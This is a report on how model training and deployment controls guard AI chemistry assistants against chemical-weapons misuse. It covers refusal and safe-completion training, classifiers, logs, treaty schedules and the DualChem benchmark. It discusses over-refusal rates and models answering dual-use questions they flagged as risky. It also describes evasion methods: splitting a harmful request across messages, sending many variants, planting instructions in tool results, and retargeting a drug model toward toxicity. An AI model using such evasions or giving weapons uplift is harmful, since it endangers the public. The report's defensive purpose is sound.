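# Safety training and deployment controls for AI in chemistry: which layer does what

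## Where safeguards sit between a user and an answer

Chemists use large language models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, to interpret results, search the literature and plan experiments. Some also let the models run software and laboratory equipment. The same models could help someone make a chemical weapon. In the *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), a safety report, OpenAI treated the three models in the family, Sol, Terra and Luna, as "High" capability in biology and chemistry. At that level, OpenAI is concerned that a model could help a novice acquire or create a known biological or chemical threat, and deploy it.

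Developers can add model-level safeguards by choosing what the model learns from or by training it to decline certain requests. They can also put deployment-level controls around the model without changing it, such as a filter on incoming questions, a limit on which tools the model can use, or a check on who is asking. Because the two types of safeguard use different information, one may miss a risk that the other handles easily.

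### Why the sorting is hard

Much of chemistry is dual-use, meaning the same knowledge can serve legitimate or harmful ends, and it is often impossible to tell from a request which the user intends. Many teaching laboratories post a chart of wastes that must never share a container, which prevents toxic gas releases but also shows how to cause one. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) gives a less obvious example from drug research, the high blood pressure drug captopril. To develop it, scientists isolated toxic components of snake venom that make human blood pressure crash. Out of context, a request for help with that work would look alarming.

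How much a dangerous answer matters depends on uplift, the extra ability a person gains from the model compared with other available means. A model provides essentially no uplift when it repeats a boiling point from a handbook, but it provides a lot when it spends twenty messages working out why a reaction keeps failing for a student who has no experienced supervisor. OpenAI builds its threat model around this second kind of help. It expects that an attacker "would likely need repeated, tailored troubleshooting across multiple steps", so it worries less about a single answer getting past one layer than about steady access over time.

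Any safeguard that sorts requests makes two kinds of mistake. A false positive is a harmless request that gets blocked, such as a question about a solvent's toxicity from a student writing a risk assessment. When the model itself refuses such a request, developers call it over-refusal. A false negative is a harmful request that gets through.

In OpenAI's biology tests, which measured the models without the controls around them, GPT-5.6 Sol refused fewer benign prompts than GPT-5.5 but gave more unsafe answers. Refusals of benign prompts fell from 8.3% to 1.1%, while unsafe answers rose from 7.4% to 8.9% on dual-use prompts and from 4.2% to 5.7% on the most severe prompts. A developer can reduce both errors only by making the safeguard better at telling benign requests from harmful ones, which is harder than making it stricter or looser.

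Average rates can also hide which users the errors affect. When Anthropic released its Claude Fable 5 model in June 2026, it reported that the model's safeguards triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average, but it had set them to block almost all biology queries. A biologist would have found the model close to useless for work, even though most customers would hardly have noticed the safeguards. Anyone buying an AI system for a chemistry department should therefore ask how often its safeguards misfire on chemists' queries.

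### The weights and the product

A model's weights are the numbers, usually many billions, that are set during training and determine how the model turns input into output. A product is the weights plus everything a company adds to them, including accounts, written instructions, filters, tools and records. Two products with the same weights can behave quite differently. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* presents one model under two names, Claude Fable 5.1 for general use and Claude Mythos 5.1 for vetted users, with looser safeguards on Mythos. On one coding benchmark, Fable scored 55.8% and Mythos 60.9%, probably because Fable's safeguards redirected some cybersecurity tasks to an older model.

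Whether a model is safe for chemistry depends on the product built around it as well as on its weights. A test of the weights alone does not measure the product's safeguards, and a test of one product does not measure the safeguards in another company's product built on the same weights. A developer that publishes the weights for anyone to download also loses control over which safeguards, if any, other people add.

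### One question, from account to log

Suppose a student purifies some benzoic acid, measures a melting point four degrees below the reference value, and asks the department's AI laboratory assistant why. A software company built the assistant on a large developer's model, and the university pays for it. Three parties therefore have some control: the developer that trained the model, the operator that built the product (here the software company) and the customer (here the university). In many deployments the operator and the customer are the same organisation.

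| Component | Information it works from | Who usually controls it |
|---|---|---|
| Account | Identity, organisation, location, any flags from earlier use | Operator for its own users; developer for the operator's account |
| Operator's instructions | Nothing about this question: the operator writes them in advance | Operator, within the developer's policies |
| Input check | The new message, often the conversation so far | Developer; the operator can add its own |
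| Model | Instructions, conversation, attached files, tool results | Developer |
| Output check | The answer as it forms, sometimes the model's internal activity | Developer; the operator can add its own |
| Tools | The call that the model sends, and little else | Operator chooses them; outside companies run some |
| Stored logs | Many conversations, over weeks and across accounts | Developer, or the customer under newer arrangements |

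When the student signs in with a university login, the operator can tell that they are enrolled on a chemistry course. The developer, which receives the question through a programming interface, may know only that it came from the software company. Identity affects the answer only if a later component uses it. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), for example, reports that OpenAI trained the model so that it can refuse a wider range of dual-use requests from users flagged as potentially high risk. The model has no extra information about the request itself, but treats it differently because of who sent it.

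Next, the system places the operator's instructions ahead of the student's message. They might state that the assistant serves an undergraduate teaching laboratory and should keep to coursework. OpenAI trains its models to give priority to the company's rules, then the operator's instructions, then the user's. The operator's instructions are only text, and they work because training has taught the model to obey them. When an automated attacker tried to persuade GPT-6 Astra to disobey its higher-ranking instructions, OpenAI measured a 99.99% success rate for the defence.

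The message then reaches an input check, typically a classifier, which is a separate and usually smaller AI system that flags requests or answers. According to a technical report on mitigations by the Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body of leading AI developers, classifiers can examine the question, the response, the conversation history, the user's past interactions, and activations, which are the intermediate calculations inside the model. Developers decide how much of this each classifier receives. A classifier that reads one message at a time can miss a harmful request that someone has split into several harmless-looking messages.

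When a classifier flags a request, the system can refuse it, send it to a human reviewer, or fall back to a less capable model. Anthropic uses this fallback for Fable 5's biology classifiers, routing flagged requests to Claude Opus 5, which is less able to help someone with bad intentions but can still answer an ordinary question. A classifier should not flag a question about a melting point.

The model then answers that the sample probably contains an impurity or leftover solvent, and suggests drying it and measuring again. All the model-level safeguards act at this point, because they are part of the weights. The developer builds them in by filtering the training data and training the model to decline certain requests. The model can judge a message in the context of the whole conversation, which a simple filter often cannot. But it cannot independently confirm that the user is a student,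 even if the user says so in the chat.

An output check examines the answer instead of the question, which helps when an innocent-sounding question leads to a dangerous answer. In GPT-5.6 Sol and Terra, classifiers monitor the model's activations while it generates the answer, and if the activations suggest that harmful content is coming, the system pauses the text going to the user. A second check then examines the content, and the system blocks it if that check confirms that it is harmful. OpenAI also trains the model's safety behaviour separately from the classifiers, so that the two are less likely to miss the same things.

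The assistant may also need to look up the reference melting point. It does this through a tool call partway through the answer, and it may make several calls before there is a final text to check. The database receives the compound's name but not the reason for the request. OpenAI warns that if another company runs the database, that company's own rules govern how long it keeps the data.

A web page or document returned by a tool can contain planted instructions meant to redirect the model. In OpenAI's tests, GPT-6 Astra resisted this attack 99.79% of the time, up from 96.23% before. The operator can limit the damage from attacks that succeed by restricting what the tools can do. The Frontier Model Forum lists several such limits, including disabling tools, restricting network access and requiring human approval before the model runs code. These limits involve almost no judgement about intent.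 For example, an assistant with no connection to the laboratory's equipment cannot operate it, even if someone persuades the model to try.

### Who keeps the record

After the student receives an answer, the system stores a record of the exchange. By default, OpenAI keeps abuse-monitoring logs for up to 30 days, and these can contain prompts, responses and classifier results. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* sets the same period for the company's most capable models, with exceptions for some eligible organisations. It explains that checking single messages is not enough because an attacker may send hundreds of slight variations of one request in the hope that one works, and each can look unremarkable alone.

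Reviewing logs therefore gives the company a wider view than any other component, but it happens last. By the time an analyst or an automated system finds a pattern, the user already has the earlier answers, and the company can only restrict the account or report what it found. Anthropic also deletes the data after 30 days unless its systems have flagged it or the law requires otherwise, so someone who spreads a project over a year could leave only fragments in any 30-day period.

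Many organisations cannot let a supplier keep their prompts. A pharmaceutical company's questions, for example, may reveal an unpatented compound. Under zero data retention, the developer keeps no prompts or answers after processing. OpenAI's existing safety systems assess each interaction separately under this arrangement. OpenAI makes customers responsible for their own users' compliance.

Anthropic and OpenAI have both designed ways to monitor use over time without holding readable content. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* describes logs kept in the customer's own cloud storage under the customer's encryption keys. Anthropic's automated systems search these logs for misuse and send any flags to the customer's staff. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) describes a similar arrangement, in which the customer gets the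 full alert and OpenAI gets only its category and severity. OpenAI can act on that information, for instance by restricting access, but only the customer can read what the user wrote. A university or chemical company therefore takes on the work of reviewing flags. The flags will not be much use if nobody there has the training to tell a strange but legitimate synthesis question from a worrying one.

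### Three levels of safeguard

The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Taxonomy of Frontier AI-Bio Misuse Mitigations* (2025) sorts safeguards by where they act. Model-level techniques change the model's parameters (its weights) during training or later adjustment. System-level techniques monitor, filter or restrict inputs and outputs without changing the parameters. Societal-level measures lie outside the AI system and its deployment, in physical controls, supply chains, regulation and coordination between organisations. This report calls system-level techniques deployment-level controls, because "system" can also mean the whole arrangement, including the model.

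The Frontier Model Forum wrote its taxonomy for biology, and its examples of societal safeguards include screening orders for synthetic DNA. Chemistry has close equivalents, such as a supplier that asks a buyer to prove an institutional affiliation, or a storeroom manager who checks who is signing out a reagent. These checks matter more as capable models spread, because somebody would still have to obtain the materials whichever model they used. The Forum argues that safeguards on one company's model may eventually become obsolete if other developers train equally capable models without any.

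The first two levels differ in whether a safeguard can be removed without changing the model's weights. The activation classifiers in GPT-5.6 read the model's internal calculations, but they are deployment-level controls because OpenAI could switch them off without retraining the model. The operator's instructions are also deployment-level controls, although they only work if the model has been trained to follow them. The stricter refusals in GPT-6 Astra belong partly to each level, since training creates the behaviour and a flag on the user triggers it.

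Practice has changed quickly since the taxonomy was written. In July 2025 every member firm's safety framework mentioned refusal training and automated monitoring of inputs and outputs, but the Forum marked identity verification as experimental or proposed. By September 2026 Anthropic was offering Mythos 5.1 only through programmes that vet their users.

### Information and power

The student's next message asks for help handling a highly toxic reagent. The model can decline the request, but it cannot check whether a supervisor has approved the experiment. The supervisor knows, but has no access to the model's weights or the developer's classifiers. The university could ask the operator to pass the approval along, or it could apply to the developer for trusted access, which loosens safeguards for people whose identity and purpose have been checked. If the student never had approval and has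 been asking similar questions from three accounts, neither the model nor the supervisor is likely to notice, although the evidence is in the logs.

The system's designers have to work through cases like these one at a time, asking which component has the information to detect a given risk and whether that component can also stop it.

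## Sorting chemistry requests by what is needed to judge them

The best-known government lists of dangerous chemicals are the three schedules of the Chemical Weapons Convention, a treaty in force since 1997, which the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) implements. The treaty does not use these schedules to define a chemical weapon. The reasons for that also apply to AI systems, even though refusing any request that mentions a listed compound would be the quickest way to decide which chemistry requests to block.

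### How the treaty defines a weapon

Article II of the Chemical Weapons Convention defines a toxic chemical as any chemical that can kill, temporarily incapacitate or permanently harm people or animals through its action on life processes. A precursor is any reactant that takes part, at any stage, in producing one. These definitions cover many of the chemicals in an ordinary laboratory. The treaty counts them as weapons unless they are intended for permitted purposes, "as long as the types and quantities are consistent with such purposes". Permitted purposes include industry, farming, research, medicine, protection against chemical weapons, and law enforcement.

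This rule, the general purpose criterion, can give different answers for the same substance. Police can lawfully use tear gas, but an army that uses it as a method of warfare is using a chemical weapon, as the OPCW's *What is a Chemical Weapon?* explains. Water companies disinfect drinking water with chlorine, which becomes a weapon when someone releases it to hurt people. The criterion is also meant to cover chemicals that nobody has developed yet, according to *What is a chemical weapon?* on The Trench, an arms control specialist's website.

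Inspectors cannot observe intent, so the wording about types and quantities gives them something they can check. A few grams of a toxic compound would be reasonable for a laboratory that calibrates detectors with it, while two hundred kilograms would need considerable explanation.

According to the OPCW's *Annex on Chemicals*, the schedules identify chemicals for verification, which in practice means declarations and inspections, and "do not constitute a definition of chemical weapons". The treaty's guidelines for placing a chemical in a schedule weigh its danger against its ordinary uses. Schedule 1 is for chemicals that have a history as weapons, or a high potential to become them, and little or no permitted use. Schedule 2 chemicals pose a significant risk, and industry does not make them in large quantities. Schedule 3 chemicals also pose a risk, but industry may make them on a large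 scale. In Britain, for example, a site that expects to produce more than 30 tonnes of a Schedule 3 chemical in a year must declare this in advance, according to the UK National Authority's *Chemical Weapons Convention* (2025). If an AI company used the schedules as a blocklist, its model would refuse to discuss chemicals that the treaty expects factories to make.

### Why a list of compounds is not enough

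Even the most tightly controlled chemicals have legitimate uses. The OPCW's *Guide to Schedules* (2018) notes that scheduled chemicals, including those in Schedules 1 and 2, can be important to science and the economy. Nitrogen mustard, a blister agent in Schedule 1, was one of the first chemotherapy drugs, and doctors still use a form of it to treat a skin lymphoma.

Blocking structural features instead of whole compounds does not solve the problem. Campbell, Herington and White (2023), in *Censoring Chemical Data to Mitigate Dual Use Risk*, pointed out that a group of atoms that contributes to toxicity in one molecule may be essential in a nontoxic one. Some dangers also would not appear on any list of weapons. Alampara, Aneesh and colleagues (2025), in *General purpose models for the chemical sciences*, gave the example of bleach, which seems benign but can become hazardous when combined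 with other substances. They concluded that "dangerous chemical knowledge" is hard to define because a chemical's properties depend on context.

Lists also lag behind chemistry. Member states agreed to add the Novichok nerve agents to Schedule 1 in November 2019, twenty months after an attack with one in Salisbury, England. According to the *Handbook on Chemicals* page from India's National Authority for the Chemical Weapons Convention, the 2024 edition of the OPCW's reference handbook covers 2,236 scheduled chemicals, including 84 new additions to Schedule 1. Some entries cover whole families of related compounds, including ones nobody has made, but only compounds that resemble a known agent. In the OPCW's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a group of scientific advisers saw AI as a way to anticipate threats that the existing schedules may not cover.

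Chemicals are also hard to recognize by name. Aspirin has a systematic name, several brand names, a registry number and a structure that chemists can write as a string of characters. A filter that looks for the word "aspirin" will miss most of these. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Leveraging Cheminformatics to Bolster the Control of Chemical Warfare Agents* (2020) notes that versions of a chemical with different isotopes have different registry numbers, and that an official cannot easily tell whether a compound belongs to a chemical family that a control list covers in a single entry.

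Software can do much of this matching. American University has released a free tool that converts a name or other identifier into a molecular structure, then checks the structure against several control lists, including the schedules. An AI company could put a similar tool in its input check. The tool would detect that a user is asking about a Schedule 2 precursor, but not whether the user works at a factory that makes it.

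### A drug model turned towards toxicity

The organisers of a Swiss arms control conference invited Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, a drug development company, to speak about how others might misuse AI for drug discovery. "The thought had never previously struck us," its researchers wrote afterwards. King's College London's *Artificial intelligence could be repurposed to create new biochemical weapons* (2022) describes how they prepared. The company's software penalised toxicity when searching for new drugs, and the researchers made it reward toxicity instead.

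The model generated 40,000 molecules in under six hours, including a known nerve agent and new molecules that it predicted would be even more toxic. Fabio Urbina and colleagues published the result in 2022, and Scientific American's *AI Drug Discovery Systems Might Be Repurposed to Make Chemical Weapons* reported that they also briefed the White House science office.

The 40,000 molecules were predictions, and the researchers made none of them. Campbell and colleagues noted that the new ones could not be tested safely. Alampara and colleagues argued that synthesis would take expertise, controlled precursors and specialised equipment far beyond the reach of most non-state actors. Von Csefalvay (2022), in *A different shade of grey*, dismissed the idea of AI inventing chemical warfare agents as an "unreasonable spectre" because the world already has enough of them.

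These are good reasons to doubt that the experiment brought anyone much closer to a weapon. But the list still has a gap, because a molecule that nobody has described before has no name to look up, and a structure search will also miss it unless it belongs to a listed family. A filter on requests might not have helped much either, because the company also asked the model to predict toxicity in its ordinary work, and the experiment differed in how the prediction was used. One of the paper's recommendations was to offer such models through an interface that their owners control, with the code and data available on request, so that the owners keep some say over how people use them.

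### Five questions to ask of a request

A request to an AI system usually identifies the chemical, and sometimes the quantity. It seldom establishes the purpose, because a user can type any purpose they like. The OPCW advisers suggested the acquisition or synthesis of scheduled or toxic chemicals "without legitimate context" as one possible indicator of AI misuse. This indicator has the same difficulty, because a single message tends to lack context.

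It is therefore often impossible to tell from a request's content alone whether it is legitimate. The designer can use five questions to find the missing fact and a component that could supply it.

| Question | Why the answer matters | Where the answer usually comes from |
|---|---|---|
| What action does the user want? | An explanation gives less practical help than a plan or a finished product | The message, or the whole conversation if the user has split up the request |
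| On what kind of compound? | A common solvent, an untested drug candidate and a nerve agent carry different risks | The message, with structure-matching software if the name is unclear |
| Who is asking? | A trained chemist and an anonymous stranger may send identical words | The account, or an identity check for trusted access |
| In what setting? | A plant that handles a toxic gas every day has reasons to ask about it that a homework assistant's users lack | The operator's instructions |
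| With which tools attached? | A wrong decision does more damage if the system can order materials or run a reaction | The operator's record of what it has connected |

For each kind of request the product is likely to receive, the designer goes through the questions and checks whether any missing answer would change the decision. If not, the system can act on the information it already has. Otherwise, the safeguard belongs with the component that has the answer or can get it. If no component can, the designer has to choose a default and accept the false positives or false negatives that result.

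The first question takes some judgement. Campbell and colleagues describe misuse as a series of steps, from choosing a method of harm through design, manufacture and testing to deployment, with a barrier at each one. The answer depends on how far the requested action would help someone past one of those barriers. Troubleshooting a synthesis helps with manufacture, for example, but a paragraph on the history of chemical warfare doesn't help with any of the steps.

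The third question is about competence as well as malice. Alampara and colleagues distinguish users who mean harm from uninformed ones, such as a chemistry undergraduate who does not realise that an answer is dangerous or wrong. Refusing the undergraduate may be worse than answering with a clear warning. To guard against malice, the OPCW advisers propose that companies selling synthesis-planning tools verify users' identity and, where appropriate, their affiliation and purpose before giving them advanced capabilities. They also list sending sensitive queries through anonymised programming interfaces as a possible sign of misuse. This is a weak sign on its own, because companies with trade secrets may do the same.

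### Six requests

Suppose someone asks a general chatbot how nerve agents harm the body. The compounds are among the most dangerous in the Chemical Weapons Convention's schedules, but the user is only asking for an explanation, and the OPCW publishes one: the agents block an enzyme called acetylcholinesterase, which leaves muscles and glands overstimulated. A nursing student, a journalist and a poisoner would all get the same public information, so the request can be judged without identifying the user. The first question doesn't show where the conversation will go, but if the user then asks about obtaining an agent, a safeguard that reads the whole conversation can detect the change.

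Suppose a laboratory technician asks how to dispose of an old bottle of a reactive chemical. The model mostly needs to know what is in the bottle, how much is left, and whether it has degraded, and it can ask the technician. It also needs the site's waste rules, which the operator can supply by connecting the assistant to the laboratory's inventory and procedures. Refusing would be a poor default, since the bottle will still be there and the technician may try a more dangerous method. The more serious risk is probably a wrong answer. Alampara and colleagues warn that models can make up safety protocols, so for this request the operator should put more effort into providing reliable documents than into checking the technician's motives.

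Process scale-up is harder to judge. A chemist who has made ten grams of a compound and wants to make fifty kilograms might ask how to keep the reaction from overheating. Much of the answer is engineering that applies to thousands of reactions. But the treaty's definition includes quantity for good reason, and fifty kilograms of the wrong compound would be alarming. Judging the request requires knowing what the product is, which may not be obvious if the chemist refers to it by a company code. The model can ask for the structure, and matching software can check it against control lists. It also matters whether the chemist works somewhere that makes chemicals on this scale, which a verified organisational account can establish. The company's compliance staff will know whether the project has approval.

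In drug design, a user might upload five hundred candidate molecules and ask the system to rank them by predicted toxicity. A chemist looking for the safest candidates and someone looking for the most poisonous ones would need the same ranking. Making the predictions less accurate would be a bad solution because, as Campbell and colleagues stress, chemists need accurate toxicity predictions to avoid harming people by accident. Judging the request depends on knowing what the user will do with the ranking. Neither the message nor the answer contains that information, so an output check is of little use. A log of the design tool's later runs might help, because it would show which molecules the user took forward. The operator could also build the tool to search only for lower toxicity, which would remove most of the need to guess.

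The fifth request goes to an assistant that can send work to a cloud laboratory, a facility that runs experiments for remote customers. The user asks it to carry out a short synthesis and ship the product. The OPCW advisers cite a count of 15 organisations that offer such services, and warn that monitoring purchases of chemicals and equipment may give only a partial picture when the customer handles neither. The model may be able to judge the chemistry, but it has no information about who will receive the product or whether they are equipped to handle it. The laboratory can find this out, and it can authenticate the customer, examine the job before any equipment starts, and keep a record. It should make these checks even if the assistant has already approved the request, because the laboratory is the last point at which anyone can stop the reaction.

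In the last case, a user asks a public chatbot how to make a nerve agent. The user may claim to work at a defence laboratory, and this may be true, since the Chemical Weapons Convention permits research into protection against chemical weapons. The OPCW's advisers recommend that its staff explore AI tools that could identify new routes to known agents, particularly routes that rely on uncontrolled chemicals. A few people therefore have a legitimate reason to ask, but only a vetted programme could establish their identity and authorisation, and they should get any such help in a separate, restricted deployment. On the public chatbot, no answer to the remaining questions would change the decision, so the model can refuse immediately.

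A model should not refuse every request that involves a scheduled agent, though. Saxitoxin, a natural toxin, is in Schedule 1, the strictest list, but laboratories that test shellfish for it need small reference samples. A technician who asks how to store one safely is asking about ordinary laboratory safety. A model that has learned to judge the requested action as well as the compound can answer without knowing who the technician is.

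## What refusal training and safe completions can settle

A technician who asks how to store a shellfish toxin uses much the same vocabulary as someone who wants to make it. The model has to distinguish these requests using what it learned in training, because the developer fixes the weights before either request arrives.

### How a model learns to decline

Developers first train a language model to predict the next word across an enormous amount of text, a stage called pretraining. At this point the model has no habit of refusing. Given a question about a poison, it continues the text in some plausible way, which could be an answer, another question or a passage of fiction. Developers can leave dangerous material out of the pretraining text, but the model learns to refuse in later training.

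*From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues at OpenAI, 2025) outlines that later training, which usually starts with supervised fine-tuning. The developer gathers prompts, pairs each with the response it wants, and adjusts the weights to make those responses more likely. In refusal training, some pairs match a request for help with a weapon to a polite refusal. The developer also needs pairs that match an innocent request full of alarming words to a complete answer. Otherwise the model may learn a shortcut, such as refusing any request that contains the word "toxic", which appears on many chemical labels.

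*The Dual-use Dilemma in LLMs* (2025) describes LibraChemQA, a chemistry dataset of 31,600 examples produced without manual labelling. It comes with a method for scoring both a model's ethics and its practical usefulness. In the experiments, it was hard to make a model more careful without losing some of its expertise in chemistry.

Examples can cover only a small share of the requests a model will receive, so developers follow them with reinforcement learning. The model writes answers to many prompts, each answer gets a score, and training makes the high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare answers, and the developer trains a separate reward model to predict which ones they would prefer. The reward model can score far more answers than people could read. Another version replaces the human judges with an AI model, which is cheaper.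 Either way, the trained model picks up the judges' mistakes. If the judges can't tell an ordinary purification question from a worrying one, they will reward some refusals that a chemist would find absurd.

OpenAI has also trained models on the written policy itself, using a method called deliberative alignment. To produce training examples, it puts the relevant part of its policy before a prompt and instructs a model to consult it. The model writes out its reasoning and then an answer. A second model, which also has the policy, removes the examples with unsafe answers. OpenAI then deletes the policy from the prompts and trains a new model on the remaining examples, so the new model has to learn to recall the policy and reason about it. A rule learned this way may cover a request unlike any of the examples, if the model applies it sensibly.

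OpenAI used deliberative alignment to train its o1 and o3 models. The policy they learned still amounted to a choice between complying and refusing, which suits a request for a bomb recipe but not most requests in dual-use chemistry.

### Judging the answer instead of the request

Yuan and colleagues show the problem with two prompts about setting off a firework composition from a distance. Both asked for the same technical figures without stating a purpose. o3 fully answered the one that read like an engineering exercise but refused outright the one that sounded slightly more suspicious. The refusal cannot have prevented much harm if the same model would give the same figures when the request was worded differently.

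Safe-completion training, which OpenAI introduced with GPT-5 in August 2025, focuses on the output, so the model doesn't need to work out why a user wants an answer that would be harmless in anyone's hands. OpenAI also changed the test in its policy on illicit behaviour from whether the user was seeking advice or instructions for wrongdoing to whether the response would "materially lower the barrier to harmful action". Under the new test, a response can do this by providing procedural guidance, troubleshooting, sensitive data or ideas. Apparent intent can still make the model stricter. It refuses users who say they want to hurt people, even if they ask for general information that the policy would otherwise allow.

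In the fine-tuning stage, the model learns to choose among a direct answer, a general answer without operational detail, and a refusal that gives a brief reason and suggests alternatives. Most of the change comes in the reinforcement learning stage, where two reward models score each answer. One gives a safety score, *s*, between 0 for a severe or definite violation of the policy and 1 for full compliance. The other gives a helpfulness score, *h*, also between 0 and 1. An answer can earn a high *h* by doing what the user asked, or indirectly, by offering relevant alternatives and a well-explained refusal. For each answer *i*, the reward is the product of the two scores:

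*r*ᵢ = *h*ᵢ · *s*ᵢ

To see what this rewards, take a question for which a complete protocol would break the policy. The scores below are invented for illustration.

| Answer | Helpfulness *h* | Safety *s* | Reward *r* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete protocol | 0.9 | 0 | 0 |
| Bare refusal | 0.1 | 1 | 0.1 |
| General explanation, with a pointer to official guidance | 0.6 | 1 | 0.6 |
| The same explanation plus one borderline detail | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.64 |

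Because the scores multiply, the complete protocol scores zero however useful it would be. The bare refusal scores little, so the model can do better by finding something safe to say. But the answer with the borderline detail scores highest, because the detail raises helpfulness by a third and lowers safety by only a fifth. Yuan and colleagues describe the aim as maximizing helpfulness while strictly following the policy, and the formula achieves that only if the safety score falls steeply enough at the policy's edge. In chemistry, the reward model would also have to identify which details matter, since a temperature that looks like padding to a layman may be the one thing the user was missing.

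### What the change achieved

OpenAI compared refusal training with safe-completion training twice. In a controlled experiment, it trained two versions of a model similar to its o4-mini, changing only the safety training. It also compared o3, which had refusal training, with the thinking version of GPT-5, which had safe-completion training. The test used about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT, and an AI model graded four answers to each.

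GPT-5 was safer than o3 by 9 percentage points on dual-use prompts and by 10 points on malicious ones. It was also a more capable model with different training data, so safe completions may explain only part of the difference. The controlled experiment is better evidence about the method. In it, safe-completion training made the model safer on dual-use prompts and left safety about the same on benign and malicious ones. Among answers the grader judged safe, helpfulness rose slightly for benign and dual-use prompts, and by more than a point on a four-point scale for malicious ones. The larger gain came from answers that offered warnings and alternatives instead of a bare refusal.

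When the models trained on safe completions did give unsafe answers, these tended to be less harmful. The clearest figures come from a biology case study with 620 prompts for which a fully detailed answer could greatly help someone cause harm, along with some that only looked dangerous. Of o3's unsafe answers, 42.7% carried a moderate or high risk of harm, compared with 14.7% of GPT-5's. GPT-5 also gave fewer unsafe answers overall. In the controlled experiment on the same prompts, the two methods were equally safe, and safe completions improved helpfulness by roughly half a point. In biology, the method by itself seems to have made answers more helpful without changing how often they were unsafe.

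OpenAI also had people judge answers to 2,000 of the ChatGPT prompts, all on illicit behaviour, without showing them its policy. In the controlled experiment, they rated 90% of the safe-completion model's answers as safe, against 87% of the refusal-trained model's. They found the safe-completion model more helpful in 53% of comparisons and less helpful in 30%. The share of answers they called clearly unsafe was a third lower for the safe-completion model than for the refusal-trained one, and half as large for GPT-5 as for o3. OpenAI chose these reviewers for their record on office-type work, and the prompts came from ChatGPT's general users. I would not expect such reviewers to notice a single dangerous step in an answer about a reaction, so a company that sells software to chemists should repeat the comparison with chemists.

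Safe completions work best when the harmless part of an answer is useful on its own. They therefore give a developer a good middle option between answering fully and refusing for students and the public, but a much weaker one for professional chemists, whose questions are mostly about detail. A student who asks how nerve agents work is satisfied with an account of the enzyme they block. A process chemist who asks how to keep fifty kilograms of a reaction mixture from overheating already knows, in general terms, why reactions overheat, and needs numbers. When someone uploads five hundred molecules for ranking by toxicity, no general version of the ranking exists, so the model can only rank them or decline.

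Yuan and colleagues note that Anthropic's training for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, also favoured more helpful responses that stayed within policy. In OpenAI's biology tests, GPT-5.6 Sol refused far fewer benign prompts than its predecessor but gave somewhat more unsafe answers. OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra to be stricter with flagged users, bringing back some attention to who is asking. In its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in November 2026, the testing company Gray Swan estimated that a single deliberate attempt to extract help with chemical weapons had a 1.4% chance of success against GPT-6.2 Astra and a 5.7% chance against Google's Gemini 4 Neon.

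### DualChem

Most professional questions look nothing like a request for a weapon. In October 2026 Scale AI, a company that produces training data and tests models, announced a benchmark for these more ambiguous requests, described in *Introducing DualChem* (Sehwag, 2026). Scale AI built it under a research agreement with the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), part of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. Experts from CAISSI and elsewhere in the government advised on its scope and how to categorize the questions.

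Chemists, most with advanced degrees, wrote DualChem's 600 questions, and reviewers with PhD-level expertise checked each one. The questions cover molecular design, synthesis procedures, purification, validation and information management. Each is a realistic laboratory question whose answer could serve legitimate research or misuse. None is an obvious request for something harmful or an attempt to trick the model.

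Scale AI tested more than 30 leading models, which answered about 50% of the questions correctly on average. The best model reached about 67%. People with bachelor's degrees in chemistry scored about 32% on dual-use tasks without AI and about 48% with it. Since 48% is close to what the average model scored alone, the AI may have supplied most of the improvement.

Biologists have found even larger effects among people with less training. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, novices with access to AI models were 4.16 times as accurate as novices who had only the internet. Of those with access, 89.6% reported little difficulty in getting the information despite the models' safeguards. But answering a question correctly does not show that someone can carry out the work. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues (2026) reviewed transcripts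 from a 2025 trial in which novices attempted virology procedures in a real laboratory, and found that the models had frequently given incorrect advice. Models from 2026 did better on the same kind of advice, so the trial offers little reassurance now. DualChem's 48% should be read with the same caution, because a chemist who acted on the assisted answers would still have been wrong about half the time, and a wrong answer in a laboratory can ruin a week's work or injure someone.

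In DualChem's best-known finding, models frequently identified a question as potentially dual-use and then, in most cases, gave a substantive answer anyway. Whether a model recognized the risk had little to do with whether it refused. *ChemGuard-MS* (2026) found the same pattern in an audit of 22 models, which gave assistance in 73.2% of the cases where they had mentioned a chemical's regulatory status. Sehwag takes the result as a sign that refusal-based safeguards may not be enough for complex dual-use questions.

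I agree with that conclusion, but the finding doesn't show that the models were wrong to answer. The question writers tried to write requests with a legitimate reading, and most people who ask how to purify a compound have ordinary reasons. An experienced chemist whose colleague asks such a question may well notice that the technique has other uses, and will usually help. If the models had refused every question they recognized as dual-use, they would have been useless for much of the laboratory work the benchmark covers.

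Calling a particular answer a mistake requires knowing how much it would help someone cause harm and whether a less detailed answer would have served an honest user as well. It also helps to know where the model was running, because the same detailed answer might be fine inside a pharmaceutical company's own system and unwise on an anonymous website. Sehwag's announcement reports the overall pattern without sorting the answers this way, so "answered most of the time" describes how models behave but is not yet an error rate.

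Scale AI had the models rate how severe the risk was in scenarios that experts had labelled benign or harmful. The ratings agreed only weakly with the experts' judgements and varied widely from case to case. Sehwag concludes that models can notice a sensitive topic without being able to reason about what makes a question dual-use.

Safe completions depend on the model's estimate of how much harm a detail, such as a concentration or a reaction time, could do. A model that estimates this poorly will sometimes remove useful details from a harmless answer or leave dangerous ones in a harmful answer. Training could also introduce this weakness, because the reward model that produces the safety score has to make the same estimate. A reward model given a detailed policy may do better than a chatbot answering unaided, but a developer should check its estimates against chemists' judgements before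 relying on it.

### What the model can and cannot take into account

Despite their faults, model-level safeguards are present wherever the model is used, which is not true of any deployment-level control. A small software company that builds a laboratory assistant without adding a filter still gets whatever caution the model's developer trained into the weights. These safeguards also apply partway through a long task. An assistant that plans an experiment may call a dozen tools before it shows the user anything, and the model takes part in every step, while a check on the final answer comes only at the end.

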